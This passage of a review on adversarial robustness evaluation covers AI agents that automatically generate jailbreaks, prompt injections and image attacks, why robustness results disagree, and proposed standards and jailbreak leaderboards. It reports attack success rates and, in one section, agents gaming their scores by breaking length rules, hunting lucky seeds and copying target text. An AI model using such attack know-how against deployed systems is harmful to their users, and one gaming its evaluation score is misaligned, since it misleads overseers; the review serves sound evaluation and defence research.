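The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and tuning the settings, and they invented little that was fundamentally new. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a lowest loss of 0.12 when it started with the whole library of published methods, and 2.12 when it started with only one (lower is better for the attacker). The researchers suspect that their set-up limited the agents, because the smallest experiment it allowed was a full attack run.

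*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) tested how much freedom such an agent needs. Over 30 rounds, its agent edited a program that generates jailbreaks for GPT-4.1. In the later rounds, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The best single rounds were much closer, at 83% with new templates and 85% with full rewriting. Three language models judged success by majority vote, so the agent could have benefited from their mistakes. To limit this, Gautam and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with 1,100 human labels and replaced the judges' original instructions, which raised average precision from 67% to 91%.

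### What a failed agent shows about a defence

AutoAdvExBench tests agents against a fixed set of defences, so a higher score means a better attacker. When someone uses an agent to test a new defence, the result is harder to interpret because it depends on both the defence and the agent.

An attack that succeeds within the budget proves that the tested version of the defence can be broken, however the agent found the attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so a success on their benchmark does not prove that the original defence can be broken.

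An agent's failure to break a defence is stronger evidence of robustness if the agent usually breaks weak defences. Suppose 50 of 100 new defences are weak and an agent breaks 40% of the weak ones. It breaks 20, leaving 80 survivors, of which 30 are weak. A surviving defence therefore has a 37.5% chance of being weak, compared with 50% before the test. If the agent broke 90% of weak defences, only 5 of 55 survivors would be weak, or 9%. A benchmark score helps to estimate this rate, but only for defences like those in the benchmark. Sonnet 3.7's success rate was 0% or 31% depending on the software library.

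An agent's failure to break a defense can be weak evidence that the defense is robust. For "Ensemble everything everywhere", which is in the benchmark, the March paper lists a result from only one of six agents, which lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. Zhang and colleagues had lowered it to about 11% on their own trained copy, and even AutoAttack had lowered it to 61.8%.

The choice of agent can affect measured robustness as much as the defence does. On one exercise, Sonnet 3.5 reduced accuracy from 92.3% to 0.2%, while Sonnet 3.7 did not reduce it at all. With extended reasoning switched on, Sonnet 3.7 reduced it to 0%.

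*AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite prompt injections with few queries. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, it raised the success rate against the PIGuard detector from zero to 28%. Nasr and colleagues' search achieved higher success rates against PIGuard on two other models, so an attacker could probably exceed 28%. Some defences protected the agent from AutoDojo, especially those that restrict what the agent can do.

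*APEX* (2026), which introduces another defence, tried this attacker and found that it did little better than the original fixed attacks. The paper left these results out of its adaptive tests because the attacker had put too little pressure on the defence. Leaving them out was sound, and better than presenting the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness.

### Agents as routine evaluators

*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should, at a minimum, withstand attacks developed by agents. Like Croce and Hein's proposal for AutoAttack, this is reasonable as long as defences that pass still get further tests.

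Agents are cheap compared with experts. The March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model fees, and attacking all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor. Gautam and colleagues spent $116 and about 15 hours to produce two sets of 200 attack prompts. But for some defences, most of the computing time goes into running the defence itself. Du and colleagues needed nine days for each experiment on DiffPure, so an agent that repeated the full experiment 100 times would need about two and a half years on the same hardware. The agent would have to develop its attack on a few images first, which makes the feedback noisier.

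Agents are more predictable when they follow a specified test than when they invent an attack. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents written instructions for a fixed audit of medical prediction models, including a one-step gradient attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs correctly, and the older GPT-4o completed 11. Agents can therefore carry out a specified test reliably, but they also reproduce its weaknesses, and a one-step attack can miss nearly all of a model's vulnerabilities. The two *Claudini* runs against the safeguard model, which required inventing an attack, produced very different algorithms, although their success rates differed by only two requests out of 40.

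An evaluator can avoid much of this by separating the search for attacks from the measurement of how well they work. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which uses agents to find weaknesses in other agents, tests the attacks it finds on new cases, with one attempt each and no further search. Anyone can then repeat the measurement, even if another search would have found different attacks. Agents can also keep a fixed set of attacks up to date. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), an automated system turned published jailbreaks into working code, and the strongest succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of ten models.

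A benchmark will overstate an agent's ability to attack new defences if the agent remembers published attacks from its training data. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought this had little effect, because even giving the agent the published attack paper did not significantly help. That result is weaker evidence about newer agents, given how much Opus 4.6 gained from a library of earlier attacks. Adding defences that appeared after a model's training can reduce the problem. When the goal is to test a defence, however, remembering attacks is an advantage, because real attackers also read the literature and a remembered attack that works is as conclusive as a new one.

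Agents also need supervision because they may raise their score without improving the attack. Late in one *Claudini* run, the agent made the attack string longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds. These tricks lowered the loss on the training request but did not help on new ones. GPT-5.5 found another shortcut, copying the target text into the starting input. For image defences, evaluators can guard against this by using a separate program to check the saved images, as one team did after the bug in its attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere".

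The hardest problem is that the robustness estimate changes with each new attacking model. A defence tested in 2025 may look better than one tested in 2026 only because it faced a weaker agent, so comparing them requires running the newer agent on both. The old results remain valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, so an evaluator can keep the lowest accuracy found so far for each defence, as RobustBench does. The evaluator can also keep the altered images and the name of the agent that produced them.

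## Why two evaluations of the same model can differ

A robustness result depends on both the model and the evaluator's choices. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists four of these choices: the procedure for finding failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of them can change the result for the same model. When two evaluations disagree, it matters which choice caused the difference, because some differences reveal a mistake and others only mean that the evaluators measured different things.

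### What counts as a real contradiction

Two evaluations contradict each other if they make incompatible claims about the same quantity under the same threat model. Most differences between attack results don't meet this definition. Suppose one evaluator reports 60% robust accuracy for a model and another reports 45%, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each figure is an upper bound, so both can be correct, and the true value is at most 45%. The lower figure holds as long as its adversarial examples are valid, which means that the changes are within the budget, the images keep their original labels, and the examples fool the model itself rather than only a stand-in. The two evaluations contradict each other only if the first evaluator claims that the true value is about 60%.

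A certificate and a valid adversarial example for the same input contradict each other. SoundnessBench used such contradictions to expose false proofs from three verifiers. Likewise, if certificates cover 50% of a test set and an attack leaves only 45% accuracy on it, at least one evaluation contains an error.

### Changing one factor at a time

Before looking for a cause, the evaluator should check that both results come from the same trained model and the same test inputs. A model retrained from published code is a different model. In the unstable TRADES runs, a new random seed was enough to halve accuracy under AutoAttack. The evaluator can then test six possible causes, starting with those that need the least new computation:

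1. **A different quantity.** Recompute both results with one formula, using the record for each input.
2. **A different success criterion.** Apply one scoring rule to the saved outputs from both evaluations.
3. **A different threat model.** Measure the saved changes in both norms, then rerun one attack with the other evaluation's limits.
4. **Faulty gradients.** Keep the search and the budget, but change how the attack obtains its gradients. For example, use exact gradients instead of BPDA.
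5. **A weaker search.** Take the adversarial examples behind the lower accuracy and test them in the other evaluator's set-up. If they work there, the other search missed them. Adding steps, restarts or a new loss to the weaker attack can then show what it lacked.
6. **Sampling or seed variation.** Repeat both evaluations with new seeds and calculate how far the results could differ by chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch in the quantities being compared to a medical study that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another. For the jailbreak comparison that set the best of 392 answers against a single answer, they suggest testing 392 of the 500 strings that the rival attack builds during its search. This would give both methods the same number of attempts. They warn that such corrections are often impossible afterwards without detailed records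 of the experiment.

Different quantities can even have the same name. Talluri uses FOSC to mean the average size of the loss gradient, while the original FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget. Values of the two scores therefore can't be compared.

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence for faulty gradients by attacking it with 100 steps of PGD and changing only the scale of the logits, which they divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry in the gradient was zero, as with defensive distillation. Rescaling repaired the gradients without changing the model's predictions, so the measured accuracy fell sharply.

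### Scoring the same answers with different judges

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, changed only the success criterion. They attacked two language models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 harmful requests each, using a standard gradient attack. Eight automated judges then scored the same 1,040 answers. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

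| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| One of the researchers | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The researcher's labels show little difference between the models. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant with the moderation tool's labels but not with HarmBench's. The answers help explain both results. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that the researcher had labelled as successes, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Some of these misses may come from a different definition of harm, since HarmBench treated an absurd news story as parody. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the researcher had not labelled as successes. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons,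 which no sensible definition would count as successes.

The cutoff for success matters too. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Rescoring also shows which answers are most worth checking by hand. The eight judges all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers and disagreed on the other 112. Large differences between attacks remained whichever judge was used. A second attack, which removes the model's internal signal for refusing, had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than the first under every judge.

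### Attacks transferred between models

In a transfer attack, the attacker generates adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and uses them unchanged against another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports how well such attacks work on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using 500 images that every model classified correctly before the attack.

Different evaluations can suggest that adversarial examples usually transfer between models or that they rarely do. Under a common protocol, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and any wrong label counted as a success, PGD succeeded 78.5% of the time on average, using an adversarially trained vision transformer, Swin-B, as the surrogate. Under a stricter protocol, with a budget of 4/255 and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best of seven attacks averaged only 14.3%. The surrogate, attack and budget all differ, so the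 comparison can't show which factor mattered.

Keeping ResNet-50 as the surrogate separates the attack from the budget. The table compares PGD with OPS, an attack that transforms the image during the search:

| Attack | Average success at 16/255 | Average success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% |

Reducing the budget lowers the success rate of OPS by 57.6 points but that of PGD by only 3.4. Replacing PGD with OPS raises the success rate by 65.7 points at the larger budget and 11.5 at the smaller one. The effect of each change depends on the other factor, so an evaluator who varies one factor at a time should report how the others were set and, if possible, test all the combinations.

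The surrogate had a similarly large effect. At 16/255, replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with the robust Swin-B raised PGD's success rate from 6.2% to 78.5%. The attacker's goal also mattered. When OPS had to produce one particular wrong label at 16/255, its success rate fell from 71.9% to 11.7%.

The researchers argue that large budgets overstate transfer because heavy distortion makes any model less accurate. But the size of the changes alone can't explain the 78.5%, since the changes PGD made using ResNet-50 had the same limit and rarely fooled the other models. Changes made on a robust model may damage a picture's content more, and showing the images to people would help test this. Transfer can also be high under the stricter budget of 4/255, where a simple transfer attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against defences that purify images before classification.

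### Applying the rules during the attack

In *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker changes financial records instead of images. A change that fools the model is useless if it makes the record invalid. For example, a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly payment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,500 without changing the payment, the record is inconsistent because the payment should be $315.54, and a lender could reject it without running the model.

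Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults, using the same perturbation budget and number of steps each time and varying only how the attack handled such rules. The score in the last column measures how well the model ranks likely defaults above other loans. Higher is better, and the score on unaltered records was 0.308. All figures are averages over three seeds.

| Handling of the rules | Valid records that changed the prediction | Model's score |
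|---|---|---|
| Ignore them, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| Correct the monthly payment after every step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| Also freeze fields that a borrower can't change | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |

The model looks almost unharmed when invalid records are filtered out after the attack, but thousands of valid records fool it when the rules are applied during the attack. These counts are consistent because a count of successful attacks is a lower bound on the number of vulnerable records. The figure of 3.7 therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

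Surprisingly, the attack succeeded more often when it had fewer fields to change. Every record allowed in the last row is also allowed in the middle row, so a perfect search would find at least as many successes in the middle row. The search in the middle row therefore missed hundreds of valid attacks. Each version changed about 2,830 predictions, but in the middle row more than a quarter of the altered records broke rules that the attack did not repair. Freezing the fields apparently kept the search from breaking those rules.

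On a dataset of online payments, correcting invalid categories during the attack raised the number of valid successes from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the fields outside the attacker's control lowered it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that most of the useful information in this dataset is in fields the attacker can't edit. An evaluator should therefore report separately whether a record is valid and whether a real attacker could produce it.

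The protocol also reversed a ranking of models on the payment data. Under an unrestricted Square Attack, the neural network scored best (0.109) and XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, scored worst (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost scored best (0.548) and the neural network scored worst (0.432). The neural network scored 0.433 on unaltered records, almost the same as its filtered score, so the filtered ranking probably reflects how well the models work without an attack.

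### How much difference chance can explain

If an evaluator tests n randomly chosen images and measures a robust accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

| Measured robust accuracy | Images | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 256 | ±4.6 points |
| 50% | 256 | ±6.1 points |
| 50% | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 50% | 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

The first row has the same number of images as the test that gave DiffPure one of its lowest scores. The margin covers only the choice of images. A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy by far more than three points, however many images the evaluator uses. If two evaluators both use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the choice of images can't explain any difference between their results.

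When two evaluations use separate samples, the sampling error in each adds to the uncertainty in the difference between their results. With 1,000 images each and accuracies near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about ±4.4 percentage points, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Comparing two attacks on the same images gives a much smaller margin of error than comparing them on separate samples. Some images are harder to attack than others, and with separate samples one evaluator may draw more of the hard ones. Using the same images cancels out this variation, so only the images on which one attack succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison.

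Suppose attack A leaves 500 of 1,000 images correctly classified and attack B leaves 480. B breaks 25 images that A missed, and A breaks 5 that B missed. The difference is still two points, but the margin is now

1.96 × √( 25 + 5 − (25 − 5)²/1,000 ) / 1,000,

or about ±1.1 points. McNemar's test treats the 30 disagreements like coin tosses. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen only about once in 3,000 comparisons. Wan and colleagues used this test to compare their two attacks. For the two language models they used a test for separate samples, although both models had received the same requests, so a paired test might have been more sensitive.

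Chance matters most when failures are rare. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, a random sample of 520 prompts will contain no failures 59% of the time. If two evaluators each draw their own sample, 48% of the time one will find a failure and the other won't. Kaur calculates that finding no failures in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely for a model with a 0.1% failure rate as for one with a 0.05% rate, so that result barely helps to tell the two models apart.

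More test records don't help much if few belong to the class being detected. One of the FraudBench datasets has 284,807 card transactions, but only 0.17% are fraudulent. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that, so each test set had about ten fraudulent transactions. Over three seeds, the neural network's average score fell from 0.683 to 0.598 under attack, but the standard deviation between seeds was 0.262. Comparing the two scores within each seed would give a better estimate of the attack's effect, for the same reason that pairing images does.

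### Talluri's five contradictions

Talluri reviewed nine sources on robustness evaluation and listed five contradictions between them, calling them "incompatible empirical conclusions that cannot simultaneously hold". Only the one about diffusion-based purification clearly fits that description.

Talluri cites Croce and Hein and RobustBench as evidence that fixed sets of attacks are reliable, and cites work on multiple types of attack as evidence that they are not. But Croce and Hein tested each model under one norm and budget, and proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. Dai and colleagues allowed nine types of change to the image, so their results concern a different threat model. They also used two of AutoAttack's attacks for the ℓp part of their benchmark. Talluri also overstates the original result, saying AutoAttack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on over 50 models, when Croce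 and Hein report a drop that large for 13.

Two evaluations can rank the same models differently if one uses average robustness across threat models and the other uses worst-case robustness. Dai and colleagues rank models both ways, and different models lead the two lists. Both rankings can be correct because they measure different quantities. In Talluri's experiments, the gap between average and worst-case robustness is 11.2 points. Talluri gives it as more than 23 points, but that figure, 23.5, is the drop from accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks to the lowest accuracy under any of the norms. Croce and Hein did not claim that average robustness is close to worst-case robustness, since they did not average over different threat models.

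The original evaluation of DiffPure, a diffusion-based purification defense, reported 70.6% robust accuracy, but later one-draw tests at the same budget found 46% to 48%. Both figures can be valid upper bounds on DiffPure's robustness, but they can't both be accurate estimates of it, and the later attacks show that the original estimate was too high. Some tests report even lower scores, but they count repeated draws or allow perceptual changes, so they aren't part of this contradiction.

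**Proxy metrics generalise to new kinds of model.** Talluri sets RDI, which scores classifiers using distances between features, against AutoAdvExBench, which measures how well AI agents break defences. Because the two measure different things, neither result can refute the other. Talluri also says that *RDI* acknowledges validating the score only on convolutional networks. But *RDI* tests three transformers too, and ends by recommending the score for a wide range of classifiers. There are better reasons to doubt the score. For example, *RDI* validates it with weak attacks and, for images, averages success rates over four attacks instead of counting the worst case for each image. A real contradiction would need a claim that RDI ranks a certain kind of model correctly, and a set of such models that a strong attack ranks differently.

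Li and colleagues found that whether TRADES masks gradients depends on the training settings and the random seed. One person can therefore train a sound model with TRADES while another trains a masked one, and both can report their results correctly. These findings contradict only the claim that TRADES never masks gradients, which a single unstable run is enough to refute. Talluri attributes the view that TRADES is safe from gradient masking only to "users" and lists no publication that makes the claim.

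## Proposals for shared standards

A shared standard would set in advance some of the choices that make evaluations of the same model disagree. It can specify the threat model, the attacks, the effort spent on them, or what the evaluator has to report. Existing proposals differ mainly in which of these they leave to the evaluator.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 that specifies most of what evaluators should report but lets them choose the threat model and the attacks. They included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of. The first group of items covers mistakes, any one of which can invalidate a result.

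| Recommendation | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| State the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | A claim that no experiment could refute |
| Run adaptive attacks on the complete defence | An attack that skips or mishandles a component |
| Release the trained model, the code and a one-line script that classifies an input | Mistakes that outsiders could otherwise not find |
| Report accuracy on unaltered inputs, and how often the defence rejects them | Robustness gained by failing on ordinary inputs |
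| Check that more steps and larger budgets help the attack | A faulty attack |
| Plot success against budget until it reaches 100% | A search that gets stuck |
| Compare attacks input by input | Inputs that only a supposedly weaker attack breaks |
| List every attack and its settings | A badly tuned attack |

The threat model must assume the attacker knows how the defence works, although the defender may keep a small secret, as in cryptography. The secret must be easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to work out from the model's answers. Adding one fixed random vector to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

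The second group contains pitfalls that apply to many defences but not all.

| Recommendation | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Use attacks that really differ | Near-copies of one attack counted as independent tests |
| Try an attack without gradients, and one that sees only the final label | Masked gradients or masked confidence scores |
| Transfer examples from a similar model | A component that only blocks the search |
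| Average over a defence's randomness, and also test with it fixed | An attack that would fail even without the randomness |
| Replace steps that have no usable derivative | Shattered gradients |
| Double the number of iterations | An attack that stopped too early |
| Vary the starting point and other settings | A result that depends on one lucky setting |
| Compare with the lowest known accuracy of earlier defences | Apparent progress over a figure already refuted |
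| Test rotations, noise and corruptions if the claim is general | A defence that works against one type of change |

The remaining items suit fewer evaluations. For extra evidence about the model, the evaluator can look for a proof of robustness, try at least 10,000 random changes per input, run both targeted and untargeted attacks, and test the defence on something other than images. Other items check the attack. If a defence has several components, removing the protective ones should make the attack succeed, and a new attack should first break a defence known to be weak. The last item is to count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does.

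Carlini and colleagues describe the list as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all. They warn readers not to follow the list mechanically, so it would make a poor pass-or-fail standard.

Later re-tests give some idea of how well researchers followed the checklist. Nearly all the defence papers of 2020 included an adaptive attack, yet Tramèr's group broke all thirteen defences they selected. Researchers were therefore nominally following the most important item, but often not well enough. Other items were easier to neglect. The ten-step attack on the ensemble diversity defence would have failed the doubling check, and in the 2025 validation of RDI a black-box attack did better than PGD on 18 networks. The AutoAdvExBench team tried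 to run the released code for 211 defence papers and succeeded with 46, although some of the papers were older than the checklist.

### Auto-ART

Talluri, an independent researcher, proposes fixing the attacks as well. Auto-ART is an open-source program that runs an evaluation in three main stages:

1. **Screening.** The program computes RDI, the score based on distances between features, and looks for three signs of gradient masking. One is a high "FOSC", which here means the average size of the loss gradient. The others are a large gap between white-box and black-box results, and gradients that change a lot when the input changes slightly. Two signs together trigger a warning.
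2. **Attacks.** It attacks the model under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and with spatial and semantic changes. A warning changes which attacks it prefers.
3. **Reporting.** It gives the average and the lowest accuracy over these types of change, and compares the results with thresholds that the user sets.

Talluri ran the screening on 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, and it detected 11, or 92%. In the abstract, this detection rate is misreported as the share of warnings that were right, with masking correctly identified in "92% of flagged configurations". The FOSC threshold was chosen to reach that rate on the same 12 set-ups, and the 95% confidence interval still runs from 64% to 100%.

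The reliability of a warning also depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models mask their gradients, and the screening flags 92% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 46 masked models and 95 sound ones, so about a third of its warnings would be right. The FOSC check also misses vanishing gradients. A defensively distilled model has an average gradient close to zero, which counts as a good score.

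The second figure is the agreement between RDI and AutoAttack on ten CIFAR-10 models. Talluri took the AutoAttack accuracies from the RobustBench leaderboard and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which subtracts the number of model pairs that the two methods rank in opposite orders from the number they rank in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. The reported value is 0.82. The printed scores agree on 42 of the 45 pairs and disagree on 3, which gives 39/45, or 0.87. The small difference may come from averaging over five random samples of images.

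Much of this agreement could come from differences in network design. The ten models use four designs. All five models with the largest WideResNet design are more accurate than the three with the smaller one, and the two models with other designs are the least accurate. A score that only distinguished the designs could order 32 of the 45 pairs correctly. RDI ordered 10 of the other 13 correctly, which is better than guessing but weak support for using it to choose between similar models.

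The third figure is the average drop of 23.5 points from ℓ∞ accuracy to accuracy under the worst norm, which is ℓ1 in the printed examples. A drop is credible, since the model that ranked first in ℓ∞ in Scionis's tests came 14th in ℓ1. Its size depends on the budgets, and a smaller ℓ1 budget would give a smaller drop, but Talluri lists ℓ1 budgets from 1 to 10 without saying which produced the 23.5 points. The ℓ1 test also used only one attack, so a stronger attack might have produced a larger drop.

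Talluri reports that the full pipeline takes about 14 minutes on the largest networks, compared with 90 minutes for AutoAttack. Since the pipeline also covers more types of change, it must use much less computation on each. That is acceptable for an initial check of a model but not for a final robustness figure.

Auto-ART also computes an overall security score, which is easy to inflate. The score is 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success rate) + 0.2 × the certified share. A model with 90% accuracy and no certificates, tested against one attack that succeeds 60% of the time, scores 0.52. Adding an attack that never succeeds halves the average success rate and raises the same model's score to 0.64.

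### Fixing the training

The top entries on the RobustBench leaderboard differ in network, amount of training and data, so a high rank doesn't show that the training method is better. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) holds these constant and compares more than twenty versions of adversarial training, most of them designed to reduce computation by using one gradient step per update instead of many.

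Every method trains the same small network, a form of ResNet-18, for 100 epochs on the original training images only. The optimiser and image processing are also the same. Pan and Yao run each method with three random seeds and report its accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack and a third attack, along with training time and memory. Some of their CIFAR-10 results are:

| Training method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
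|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 54.2% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |
| NU-AT | 54.6% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 53.1% | 48.6% | 1,824 s |
| SSAT | 51.5% | 38.3% | 2,121 s |

These results are good evidence that one-step training can come close to multi-step training with much less computation. Pan and Yao also write that it can surpass multi-step training, but this holds mainly against multi-step training without weight averaging, which reached 44.3%. Across the three datasets, multi-step training with weight averaging loses only once, to LIET on Tiny-ImageNet, by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

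Repeating each run was worthwhile because a single run could have made a method look much better or much worse than its average. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3 percentage points, which is about what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give.

The benchmark fixes the number of epochs rather than the computing time. LIET could run for about 270 epochs in the time that multi-step training needs for 100, and the benchmark doesn't show whether the extra epochs would help. Pan and Yao also use accuracy under ten-step PGD to choose which saved version of each model to test. This can favour a version with masked gradients, as the unstable TRADES runs showed. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET and several other methods in the comparison, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the comparison. The text doesn't state the perturbation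 budget, so that team would have to find it outside the paper.

### Official documents

Official documents mostly impose duties or define terms. The 2025 NIST report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, provides a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, but Talluri notes that it doesn't prescribe an evaluation procedure. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Talluri reports that its third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft when it went to ballot in February 2026.

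The EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that cybersecurity measures should address. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, distinguishes robustness to such attacks from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns ordinary changes in the data, and a provider could do well on only one of the two.

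The second paragraph of Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The article does not specify an attack, a budget or a minimum accuracy.

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, so these standards will matter more in practice than the wording of the article. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for them. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies writing them, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted emergency measures to finish by the last quarter of 2026. A year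 later, only the standard on quality management had been published.

Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Auto-ART's mapping to Article 15 still uses the old date of August 2026. The program can produce evidence for a regulator, but it can't establish compliance until a standard defines an appropriate level.

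The most relevant drafts are the one on accuracy and robustness and the one on cybersecurity. The first closed for comments in January 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. The second, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), went to national members for review in May. DIN, the German standards body, says the cybersecurity draft covers adversarial examples and will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate. These criteria could name a test or only require the provider to choose and justify one. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists a draft on evaluation methods for computer vision, but its title mentions accuracy and not robustness.

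### Industry tests for language models

Two industry proposals do prescribe tests, both for jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduces version 0.5 of a draft benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The benchmark grades a model's answers to hazardous requests with and without a fixed set of attacks, and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". Of 39 text models, 35 got a lower grade under attack.

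Using the same automated judge both times removes part of its error. If the judge wrongly flags the same share of safe answers in both tests, the false alarms largely cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. What remains is

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap,

where TPR and FPR are the shares of unsafe and safe answers that the judge flags. MLCommons reports that the judge passed 17.1% of unsafe answers and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If these are shares of all unsafe and all safe answers, the multiplier is 0.829 − 0.297, or 0.53, and a true gap of 20 points would look like one of about 11. The judge may also make different errors on answers to attacks, which would distort the gap further. MLCommons itself considers the error rates too high for important decisions. It planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but MLCommons still listed the 0.5 draft in June.

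The other proposal is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. Timm, Struppek and colleagues built it from 67 known jailbreak techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that experts put together. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

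| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Per combination tried, the experts succeeded about 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost above $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists among these combinations.

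The Minimal Standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so the zero results are much weaker evidence than they look. Timm and colleagues state that passing their test guarantees nothing, though failing it shows that a model lacks protection other developers already use.

### Fixed tests or adaptive ones

| Proposal | Threat model | Attacks | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 checklist | The evaluator states it | The evaluator designs them | Until more effort stops helping |
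| Auto-ART | Several preset types of change | Chosen from a preset library | Preset |
| FastAT benchmark | The same for every method | Preset | Preset |
| MLCommons draft | Single-turn jailbreaks | Preset and secret | Preset |
| Minimal Standard | Jailbreaks in five areas | Preset techniques, some secret | Preset number of combinations |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Open | Open | Open |

The main dispute is over whether the attacks should be fixed in advance or adapted to each defence. With a fixed test, two laboratories can get the same result and a regulator can apply the same rule to every company. But designers can tune a defence to a known test, as may have happened with some RobustBench entries. An adaptive test gives much better evidence that a defence works, but its result depends on who runs it.

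The leaderboard results offer some support for fixed tests. Across the ten combinations of area and model for Grok and Gemini, the success rates were in nearly the same order under random search and expert attacks, with a correlation of 0.93. A test that uses few resources can therefore find the weakest areas. But both searches used the same techniques, so the agreement doesn't extend to attacks that use other techniques. It also doesn't show which of the two models with no failures is stronger.

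Croce and Hein propose testing a defence first with AutoAttack, which is a fixed test, and then with an adaptive attack if it passes. This is also a sensible compromise for a standard, but it works only if the evaluator reports the two figures separately, because a pass on AutoAttack is easy to mistake for a certificate of robustness.

The standard would still have to specify how much effort the adaptive test requires. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, which is a good reason to set a minimum effort and no maximum. AI agents could supply some of that effort at a known price, though the standard would have to specify which agent to use.

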